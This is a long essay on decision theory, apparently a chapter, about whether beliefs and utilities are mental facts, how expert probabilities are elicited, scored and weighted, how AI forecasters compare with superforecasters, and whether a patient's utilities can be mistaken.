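The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect beliefs to preferences with the norm that someone who is more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg show that this norm can't establish that p describes the person's degrees of belief, because many functions that are not probabilities, including Zynda's b, put events in the same order as p.

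### Whether p and b describe different minds

The rule for b adds 1 to every number and then takes it off again, so p is simpler. That is a good reason to put p in the hospital's software, but not much evidence that b misdescribes Ana. Dietrich and List do appeal to simplicity when no evidence can decide between theories. However, their principle is about what a theory takes to exist, and both descriptions give Ana exactly one degree of belief for each event, so the extra 1 complicates only the formula.

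A better reply is that the choice between p and b is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected in 2008 that the standard axioms define what a probability function is, and b violates them. If rationality requires degrees of belief to obey the axioms, p and b can't be equally acceptable. A recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, answers that only functions can obey or violate the axioms, and degrees of belief are states of a person. Both p and a function that is not a probability function may accurately describe the same state.

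The draft compares measuring belief to measuring length. We normally measure length so that the lengths of two parts add up to the length of the whole, but we could use a scale on which they multiply. Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, would then need a new formula, but springs would behave the same. Similarly, Zynda's b needs a new rule for ranking options, but Ana's beliefs can stay the same.

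This reply is compatible with full mentalism, but Zynda himself drew a different conclusion from the idea of a convention. He proposed that only the features shared by all the rival functions are real. Because those functions agree on little more than which events are more likely than others, Ana could believe that success is more likely than death, but it would make no sense to say that she thinks it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need the size of such differences to explain behaviour. You would hardly pause before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. You might take longer to decide whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien, presumably because your degrees of belief in those two claims are closer together.

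The draft avoids this loss by converting between scales before comparing them. On the original scale, Ana is nine times as confident of success as of death, since 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. On Zynda's scale, we get the same ratio after subtracting 1 from each number, since 8.1 / 0.9 = 9.

Some rival descriptions differ in more than notation. Suppose Ana's confidence that an operation will succeed is about 0.95, but she is wary of risk and squares her confidence when weighing outcomes, which brings it back to 0.90. If she does this for every event, with confidence equal to the square root of the original probability p, her preferences are unchanged. Yet on the usual reading she is now more confident and more cautious. Under the draft's criterion, two descriptions are equivalent only if the beliefs in one convert into the beliefs in the other, and the utilities into the utilities. This also rules out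 descriptions that offset a change in her beliefs with a change in her utilities.

An economist might reply that a theory of choice needs only the ranking. This seems right for p and b, since the hospital will give Ana the same advice with either. The reply is less convincing when two descriptions attribute different motives to someone, because the descriptions may predict different choices in a new situation.

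### Evidence other than choices

Dietrich and List illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who picks the larger apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. If the large apple is missing, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may have complicated preferences about being seen to take the biggest apple on offer. Both explanations fit what he has done, but they could lead to different choices if his host begged him to take the large one.

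The easiest way to learn a decision maker's beliefs and desires is to ask him. A single question could distinguish Guala's two diners, who go to the same pizzeria because one likes it best and the other believes his favourite is closed. Dietrich and List see no reason to limit economists permanently to evidence from choices, when other sciences keep finding new ways to observe things that once seemed unobservable. They would also accept as evidence what people say about their reasons, how they behave in related situations, and physiological measurements.

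Evidence besides the choice itself can even show that the choice is a poor guide to belief. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off their desk, although they know that cockroaches are harmless. An observer who only saw them leave might conclude that they thought the insect was dangerous. The observer would judge their beliefs better by also listening to them and noticing their disgust.

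Similarly, perhaps a terror of anaesthetics made Ana refuse gambles she would otherwise have accepted, so that 0.95 overstates how content she is with her condition. If her surgeon has heard her talk about what she has had to give up, he could have good reason to think that 0.85 describes her desires better. Her own reports might mislead him too, since patients can be polite or embarrassed. But for a mentalist, there is a fact about her desires that the surgeon could discover and that even a complete record of her choices might not reveal.

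Ana's beliefs and desires are still facts about Ana. The surgeon's knowledge of surgery gives him no special access to them, and a relative who knows her well may be a better judge. Finding out what she believes or wants also doesn't show that she ought to believe or want something else. The record of past operations may give her good reason to become more confident of success, but mentalism gives the surgeon no comparable record for correcting her desires.

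## The view that experts supply probabilities and the decision maker supplies utilities

Decision analysts, who build formal models of choices for clients, usually get the probabilities from experts and the utilities from the decision maker. The hospital would get the chance of success from the surgeon, or whoever predicts such things best, and the 0.95 from Ana.

The view is about who should supply the probabilities and utilities, not what kind of thing they are, so mentalists and defenders of the preference-first view can both accept it. But it makes sense only if someone other than Ana can tell a good probability from a bad one.

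### French's division of roles

In *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement*, Simon French divides the questions that a decision raises into science and values. Questions of science are about what might happen and what might result from each option. Questions of values are about what we are trying to achieve and how much each result would matter. French says that almost all approaches to risk and decision analysis make this split. He calls both science and values subjective, and thinks there is seldom a single scientific view.

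French also distinguishes decision makers, experts, stakeholders (people with something at stake in the choice) and analysts, whose expertise is in the process of deciding. In a private decision like Ana's, the decision maker is also the main stakeholder. A public decision, such as whether to license a nuclear plant, may have millions of stakeholders. French expects them to disagree about values much more widely than experts disagree about uncertainties.

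An engineer can tell a government how likely a plant is to leak. If the government also asks him how many jobs would make up for that risk, he can only give his own values or guess at other people's. French calls it undemocratic and paternalistic to ask experts for preferences in decisions that affect a whole society. He recalls that between the 1970s and the 1990s, the public lost confidence in some official decisions, especially about technology, and people came to object to the term "acceptable risk".

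Experts could instead predict how the public would vote. French regards this as a return to the old approach, because he thinks the public will lose confidence unless someone consults them. His objection would hold even if the experts predicted perfectly. He prefers to combine workshops, citizen juries, web forums and opinion polls. He admits that each is questionable, but considers several together more democratic than asking experts.

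This argument is about who is entitled to speak for the public, not who can know what the public wants, so someone who thinks an algorithm could learn Ana's utilities can accept all of it.

Dividing the roles also leaves a problem for public decisions, because if the decision maker is the public, there may be no single utility function to elicit. French points out that expected utility theory applies to individuals and does not extend to democratic groups. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Whose Judgement?*, a paper on elicitation, argues that the right people to ask may differ between statistical, risk and decision analyses, and that one model may combine several people's judgements.

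### How outsiders can assess a probability

If a surgeon gives an operation a 0.9 chance of success and the patient dies, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because she expected one such patient in ten to die. But if she gave 200 patients a 0.9 chance and only 120 of the operations succeeded, her probabilities were too high. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if events to which she gives a certain probability occur with that frequency. Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated, just as a metre rule that is 99 centimetres long gives consistent but wrong measurements.

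An analyst can score individual forecasts with a quadratic scoring rule. Let *x* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports the probability *r* receives a penalty of (*r* − *x*)². The average penalty over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets a score of 0.25. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, researchers normally use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts by language models.

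Suppose the surgeon's real degree of belief in success is *p*, and she is deciding what number *r* to report. She expects a penalty of (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*:

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pr* + *r*², which we can rewrite as

expected penalty = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report affects only the squared term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. She therefore minimises her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If her probability is 0.9, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.10 for reporting either 0.8 or 1. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

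Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *x*, she would expect a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for reporting 0.9, but only 0.10 for reporting 1. She would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 1 for anything she thought more likely than not.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use. Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 days. Someone who says 0.3 every day is calibrated, but her Brier score is

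0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

and nobody could use her forecasts to choose a day for a picnic. Someone who says 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry day is also calibrated, and scores 0. Most forecasters are somewhere in between. Suppose one can identify 40 days on which rain is fairly likely, of which 24 turn out wet, and 60 on which it is unlikely, of which 6 turn out wet.

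| Forecasts over 100 days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.3 every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.6 on the 40 likelier days, 0.1 on the others | Yes | 0.15 |
| 1 on the 40 likelier days, 0 on the others | No | 0.22 |
| 1 on every wet day, 0 on every dry day | Yes | 0 |

Forecasters call the ability to tell the days apart "resolution". The forecasters in the second and third rows of the table know equally well which days are more likely to be wet, but the one who claims certainty does worse than someone who says 0.3 every day. An expert therefore needs both resolution, which comes from knowing the subject, and calibration, which comes from knowing how far to trust that knowledge.

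Renooij, in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, reports that some experts become uncooperative because they think someone could check their numbers in everyday practice. She advises analysts to explain that there are no right or wrong answers and that a number need only represent the expert's own judgement. This is good advice for getting honest answers, but her procedure later includes checking, where possible, whether the experts' probabilities match observed frequencies, and honest answers may not match them.

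### When experts are good at it

Wright and colleagues describe research that found good calibration among weather forecasters, bridge players and people predicting interest rates, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize. American weather forecasters predicted some kinds of weather better than the available statistical methods did. These forecasters have plenty of data, get detailed feedback and practise putting numbers on their uncertainty.

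Experience alone is not enough to make someone a good judge of probabilities. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found that they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can also be misleading or incomplete. A waiter who decides that some customers look stingy may serve them badly, get a poor tip and conclude that he was right. A surgeon who operates only on patients she expects to survive never learns whether the others would have survived the operation.

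Analysts often break a complicated event into simple parts, ask an expert for the probability of each, and combine the answers by the laws of probability. The results are more coherent than direct estimates of the whole event, but Wright and colleagues found them no better calibrated. They also reviewed nine studies of how people judge the risks of hazards and found little evidence that experts were more accurate than the public.

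The division of roles therefore needs a narrower idea of expertise than knowing a lot about the subject. A surgeon may know what can go wrong in an operation without knowing how often it does. Wright and colleagues say that if nobody can check an expert's probabilities, perhaps because the events are in the far future, the analyst can only make sure that they are coherent. The expert's probability then has no more outside support than Ana's has on the preference-first view.

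### Weighting experts by their performance

Another problem is that the members of an expert panel disagree, and someone has to combine their answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, usually called the Classical Model, that gives more weight to the experts who have done better on test questions.

The analyst first collects questions from the experts' field whose answers she knows or will soon know. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). Each expert gave three numbers: a low one, with a 5 percent chance that the truth was below it; a middle one, with an even chance; and a high one, with a 5 percent chance that the truth was above it.

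These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If her probabilities are accurate, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 questions should fall in the four ranges. If instead 5 fall in each, half the answers lie outside the limits she was 90 percent sure of. The analyst calculates the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, here about 0.00014, and uses it as her score for statistical accuracy.

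An expert could be accurate by always giving very wide limits, much as the forecaster who says 0.3 every day is calibrated. So the analyst also scores how narrow each expert's limits are, and multiplies this by the accuracy score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions.

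She averages the experts' distributions rather than their limits, and this choice can change the result considerably. If one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging their limits gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions spreads the probability over both experts' ranges. In the salmonella study, the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of the combined distribution was close to 200.

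Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They repeatedly set the weights using 80 percent of a study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about two in ten million.

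The advantage came from narrower limits, although the performance-weighted combinations were slightly less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. For single best estimates, the usual practice of averaging the experts' middle numbers produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights and 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their answers properly. Performance weights reduced the errors by only about another eighth.

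About three quarters of the experts would fail a standard statistical test of whether their probabilities were accurate. To check whether the differences in accuracy between experts were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed that of 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts are better than others at giving accurate probabilities.

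Independent results matter because Cooke devised the method he was testing. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 earlier studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that these analyses removed one question at a time, a method they consider biased against performance weights. Their own test favoured performance weights in 26 of 33 studies.

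The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one round of testing. For seven of those eight, the weight varied between zero and 100% depending on which questions the analysts used. The tests also use only questions with known answers, whereas clients usually hire such panels to answer questions that nobody can check soon. The clients have to assume that a person who estimates salmonella counts well will also be good at the harder question.

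### Forecasts without an expert

If all we want from experts is accurate probabilities, a program might supply them instead. The Forecasting Research Institute tests this with ForecastBench, a continually renewed set of questions about future events. Because nobody yet knows the answers, a program can't have memorised them. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, some questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases. ForecastBench compares programs with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

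In 2024, the superforecasters were clearly ahead. According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), their Brier score was 0.096, against 0.121 for the public. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster* claimed parity with superforecasters in November 2025, based partly on questions from an earlier study. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such tests on past questions as unreliable because information about the outcome can leak into what the model sees.

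By July 2026, the evidence included forecasts of events that had not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the models have probably closed the gap with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving models with superforecasters' 2024 forecasts, using a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it works with the superforecasters, but its point about the old baseline is fair.

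Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so choosing forecasters by performance seems to matter for bots as it does for Cooke's panels.

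AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares earlier successes of this kind to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no human or machine forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market prices supplied with its market questions. A program that mostly copied those prices would score well with little other information about the events.

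None of these contests shows that a program would beat Ana's surgeon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But the institute compared programs with superforecasters on other questions, so we can't conclude that programs now match domain experts too.

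A decision maker also needs the probability of each outcome under each option. Ana wants to know her chance of full health if she has the operation and her chance if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than at ordinary ones. Even a good answer to such a question may mislead Ana if it reflects how well patients who have surgery usually do. They may do better only because surgeons turn away the frailest, and she needs to know what the operation would do for her.

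### How an expert's probability becomes the decision maker's own

Suppose Ana has no opinion of her own about the operation, and a surgeon with an excellent record tells her that the chance of success is 0.9. If she trusts him completely on this matter, her degree of belief becomes 0.9 as well. Philosophers express such deference as a condition on her probabilities:

P(success | the surgeon's probability is *x*) = *x*

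This means that if Ana learned the surgeon's probability and nothing else relevant, she would adopt it. Once she does, 0.9 is her own probability in every sense that matters to the theory. It describes how confident she is, fits the bets she would make, and is the number she uses to calculate her expected utilities. She got it from the surgeon, as she did most of what she knows about surgery.

The division of roles is therefore compatible with the idea that all probabilities are personal, which de Finetti held in its strongest form. The surgeon advises Ana what to believe, and she decides whether to believe it. She might also trust him only in part. If she has noticed that about 80 percent of operations succeed when he gives them a 0.9 probability of success, she should treat his 0.9 as 0.8. She would still be learning from him, just as we can learn the time from a clock we know is ten minutes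 fast.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes deferring to people because they have more information from deferring to them because they are better at weighing it. The distinction matters when Ana knows something the surgeon doesn't, such as an unrecorded reaction to an anaesthetic. If she defers to him because he weighs evidence well, she should ask what probability he would give if he knew about the reaction, rather than adopt the one he gave without knowing about it.

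If one surgeon gives a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.97, the decision maker can't defer completely to both. She needs to decide how far to trust each, and a method like Cooke's can help if both have a track record.

### Whether the evidence allows only one answer

Two surgeons might give different probabilities even though they have read the same studies and know the same facts about Ana. Philosophers disagree about whether both could be rational. Defenders of uniqueness hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in a proposition, so at least one of the surgeons has misjudged the evidence. Permissivists hold that evidence can permit more than one.

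Permissivists can argue that people start with different probabilities before they see the evidence. Suppose one surgeon starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new operation will succeed and another starts with 0.9, and each gives that starting probability the same weight as ten observed operations. They then see nine successes in ten operations. The first moves to (5 + 9) / 20 = 0.70 and the second to (9 + 9) / 20 = 0.90. Both have updated correctly, and the laws of probability allow either starting point. A defender of uniqueness has to say which starting point was right, and nobody has found a rule for this that everyone accepts.

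Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 with an argument about arbitrariness. Suppose a juror knows that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could then take a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random, and apparently do no worse than by thinking about the evidence. But this would be absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

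Permissivists reply that the options don't look equally good to someone who already has standards for judging evidence. Under the quadratic scoring rule, for example, a surgeon whose probability is 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports 0.9 and about 0.095 if she reports 0.97. A surgeon whose probability is 0.97 expects a penalty of 0.029 if she reports 0.97 and 0.034 if she reports 0.9. So each has reason to prefer her own number to a random choice between the two, even if she admits that the other is just as rational. This answers the charge that she might as well toss a coin, but it doesn't explain why she should trust the standards she happens to have when she could easily have had others.

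Ana can decide before philosophers settle this question. If the two surgeons see 970 successes in 1,000 operations instead of nine successes in ten operations, their probabilities become 0.965 and 0.969, a difference that would rarely affect a decision. With that much evidence, almost any reasonable expert will give her nearly the same number. If evidence is scarce, permissivists will say that she is partly choosing whose starting assumptions to adopt. The surgeon's number may still be better than hers, but she has less reason to think it is the only one she could rationally hold.

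### Whether experts can keep their values out

The division of roles also assumes that experts can report probabilities without adding their own values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because they accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

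Expected utility theory makes the point precisely. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs *A* and wrongly rejecting it costs *R*, accepting it is the better choice when its probability is greater than

*A* / (*A* + *R*)

If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the threshold is 0.999. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, the threshold is 0.8. A scientist who is 95 percent sure in both cases should discard the drug and pass the buckles. If she reports only "safe" or "not safe", her client can't tell how much of the answer comes from her evidence and how much from her values.

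Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave other people to act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake can do more harm in some than in others. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict would suit everyone who might use it. Pathfinder's builders followed this strict division of roles when they let their program report probabilities but not recommend a diagnosis.

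Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and so has decided that her evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that being 95 percent confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about how confident one is. His answer seems right about having a degree of belief but less convincing about a published estimate, since somebody had to decide when to stop collecting data and which simplifications were harmless.

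Heather Douglas developed this objection in 2000. She described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancers makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. The scientist who later calculates a probability from these counts may never know that anyone made this choice. Jeffrey's advice removes one value judgement from the expert's report, but others can remain in the data. An analyst can reduce their influence by asking for the borderline cases separately and checking whether they change the decision.

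An expert's values can also distort the probability she states, even when the analyst uses a standard elicitation method. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analyze this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). They distinguish the rewards that an analyst offers for good answers from other stakes that the expert has in the event. Either can distort her stated probability unless each extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has.

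Consider the urn method, with a prize of 100 dollars for either a successful operation or a red ball. Suppose the surgeon will lose a large bonus if the operation fails, so an extra 100 dollars would be worth twice as much to her after a failure as after a success. A bet on success pays her only when she needs the money less, whereas the urn may also pay her when she needs it more. If her real probability of success is 0.9, she will be indifferent when the proportion of red balls is

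(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.82

The analyst will record 0.82, although the surgeon has answered honestly and made no mistake. If she had nothing at stake in the operation, the method would yield 0.9.

Scoring rules can encourage an expert to misreport her probability even when she has no outside stake in the event. The quadratic rule rewards honesty if she wants to minimise her expected penalty, but a surgeon who pays her penalties in money may also want to avoid a large loss. If her probability is 0.9 and she reports 0.8, her largest possible penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.64, while her smallest rises only from 0.01 to 0.04. If she is cautious enough, she will prefer to report 0.8. Kadane and Winkler show that this distortion disappears as the payments approach zero, provided that she has no outside stake.

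They find especially extreme results for a market in equilibrium. A trader who can freely buy and sell tickets on an event will keep trading until one more ticket is worth exactly its price to her. If an analyst then asks what she would pay for another small ticket, she will name the market price, whatever she believes about the event.

Analysts can look for experts who have nothing at stake, although the people who know most about an operation are often those who perform it for a living. They can also keep the payments small, or compare the experts' probabilities with the results. If about 90 percent of the operations to which the surgeon's answers assign 0.82 succeed, the analyst can discover the distortion and correct for it without knowing about her bonus. But this takes a long record of similar operations.

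## The view that a person's utilities can be mistaken

The division of roles makes Ana the only authority on her utilities. A surgeon may correct her probability of 0.90, but he has to accept her utility of 0.95. Some decision theorists and philosophers object that 0.95 can be the wrong utility even if it describes her preferences exactly.

Anyone who says that Ana's utility of 0.95 is mistaken needs a standard to judge it by. The standard could be her own purposes, which she may not achieve if she acts on that number. It could also be what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The most demanding standard is what is good for her, whatever she wants or would want.

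### Her own purposes

"Life with the untreated condition" covers many possible lives. Suppose the condition either stays mild, which Ana values at 0.97, or becomes severe, which she values at 0.57. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will become severe, so her utility for going untreated is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95

If hospital records show that the condition becomes severe in 30 percent of patients like her, the figure should be

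0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.57 = 0.85

This is the surgeon's number, and it means that Ana should accept the original operation, with its expected utility of 0.90. He has questioned only the probability implicit in her 0.95, on which he is an expert, and not anything she ultimately wants.

Someone who believes in the division of roles can accept this correction and ask the analyst to add a separate oval to the diagram for whether the condition becomes severe. But nobody can describe outcomes in complete detail, so most utilities that people state contain some guesses about facts, and experts have authority over those guesses.

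In *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, John and von Winterfeldt (1982) argued that utilities can be checked and are not "simply uncheckable value statements", because people make decisions for a purpose and can often see whether they have achieved it. People also learn their values, sometimes from an organisation's instructions and sometimes from results. A jeweller's new buyer, for example, has to learn what the firm wants in a diamond. This suggested an experiment to teach people a value function and see whether an analyst who didn't know it could recover it from their answers.

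### Recovering a function that people had learned

Twenty psychology students, none of them diamond experts, each saw 100 diamonds on a computer screen, described only by quality and size. They guessed the price of each one and then saw its "true" price. The computer calculated these prices from a formula equivalent to

price = $10,000 × [*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)*x*₁*x*₂]

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the diamond's quality and size, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. If the weights add up to 1, the last term vanishes and the function is additive, so better quality adds the same amount to the price of any diamond. With smaller weights, the features complement each other, and quality is worth more in a large diamond. With larger weights, they substitute for each other, and a diamond that excels in one feature gains little from the other. A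 tiny diamond of perfect quality cost about 900 dollars if both weights were 0.09, but about 9,100 dollars if both were 0.91.

Four students learned each of the five functions, and they learned them well. When John and von Winterfeldt fitted functions of this form to each student's last 50 guesses, the average correlation with the true prices was at least 0.97 for every group.

Each student then met one of two analysts, a professional or a graduate student. The analysts knew the function's general form but not its weights. They asked the students to compare the prices of selected diamonds, to rate the importance of quality and size, and to choose between gambles with diamonds as prizes. They also tried a hybrid method that combined the importance ratings with the price of one middling diamond. The professional did no better than the graduate student.

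Nineteen of the 20 average correlations between recovered and true functions were above 0.9. But two functions can correlate well and still give very different prices for some diamonds. The table gives the largest pricing error that each method would produce, averaged over the four students who had learned each function.

| Method | Additive, equal weights | Additive, weights 4:1 | Complementing, equal weights | Complementing, weights 2:1 | Substituting, equal weights |
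|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Importance ratings | $880 | $1,100 | $4,730 | $5,290 | $4,650 |
| Price comparisons | $2,080 | $3,630 | $1,270 | $4,070 | $1,800 |
| Hybrid | $2,060 | $3,250 | $2,230 | $3,600 | $1,840 |
| Gambles | $950 | $4,500 | $2,490 | $5,410 | $3,230 |

Importance ratings did best when the function was additive and badly otherwise, because the method assumes an additive function. Price comparisons and the hybrid method each identified the right form for 10 of the 12 students who had learned a complementing or substituting function, and gambles did so for 8. These three methods recognised additive functions in only 2 or 3 cases out of 8, but this is a harsh test because a slight error in either weight makes an additive function look complementing or substituting.

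In a second experiment, ten students learned to price diamonds by cut, colour, clarity and carat. Their later guesses correlated with the true prices at 0.96 or higher. Price comparisons revealed the right form for eight of the students, the hybrid method did so for seven, and gambles did so for only four.

But no method recovered the order of the four weights when the function wasn't additive. This finding rests on the only two students who had learned a non-additive function with unequal weights. For one of them, every method put three of the six pairs of features in the wrong order. For the other, every method reversed one pair. The largest weight was really 4 times the smallest, but price comparisons made it 17 times for one student and 10 times for the other. Since every method reversed the same number of pairs for a given student, the students may have learned the wrong order themselves,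 in which case the analysts recovered the students' false beliefs.

The experiments give some support to the methods, but mainly as ways of eliciting judgements about price. The researchers told the students to ignore any earlier ideas about diamonds and paid them according to their performance. A student who found small, flawless diamonds the prettiest would have scored badly for revealing that preference. Ana's utilities don't come from a formula that an analyst could compare with her answers.

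The gambles come closest to testing the students' own preferences. In the second experiment, for eight of the ten students, including all four who had learned an additive function, the functions recovered from gambles made the features look like substitutes. John and von Winterfeldt could not tell whether the students really disliked risk or the questions about gambles distorted their answers. The students had learned prices without any risk, so there was no correct answer for their attitude to risk, the one point on which they probably expressed a preference of their own.

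A critic of Ana's 0.95 can use these results to question whether the number reflects what she wants, because a method that distorts a function researchers know may well distort one they don't. The critic still needs another standard to say that she wants the wrong thing.

### What she would want if she were better informed

The surgeon accepted Ana's values for the mild and severe forms of her condition when making the correction. But she has never had the severe form, and her 0.57 may be based on a poor idea of what it is like.

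The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

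The informed person gives advice and need not set an example. Michael Smith, another philosopher, illustrates this with a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if he walks over while angry, he will hit his opponent, so his calmer self would advise him to leave the court.

This standard fits the way people seek advice and regret uninformed choices. It also ties Ana's good closely to Ana, because the adviser is an improved version of her and not a stranger with different tastes. On Railton's account, Ana and Ben could both be fully informed and still value the same condition differently. A surgeon who would value it at 0.85 for himself would therefore need evidence that he and Ana would respond alike before applying that value to her. Smith thinks that fully rational people would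 agree about what to want for someone in Ana's exact circumstances, which can include her tastes. If he is right, a surgeon who reasons well about her case is trying to answer the same question as she is, and his conclusion has some weight even if he is very different from her.

Under either version, knowing surgery does not by itself give the surgeon authority over Ana's values. He can tell her how severe cases progress, patients who have had the severe form can tell her what it is like, and a relative may be best at predicting how she would react to it.

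### Learning one's own utilities

Ana might also learn what she wants by trying things. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of this, called adaptive utility, in the 1970s. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, illustrates it with the example of a woman choosing between an apple and a banana for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana.

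In the theory, her utilities depend on an unknown quantity θ, which stands for her true preferences. She gives each possible value of θ a probability and averages over them:

u(*r*) = Σ P(θ) × u(*r* | θ)

where *r* is a reward, such as a banana, and u(*r* | θ) is its utility if θ describes her true preferences. When she learns something about her tastes, she updates P(θ) by the ordinary rules of probability.

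Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2. The banana's expected utility is 0.55, so she should take the apple if she will only ever have one lunch. If she is going to have ten, apples every day would give her a total of 6. If she starts with a banana, she can have whichever fruit she prefers for the other nine days, and her expected total is

0.55 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 7.3

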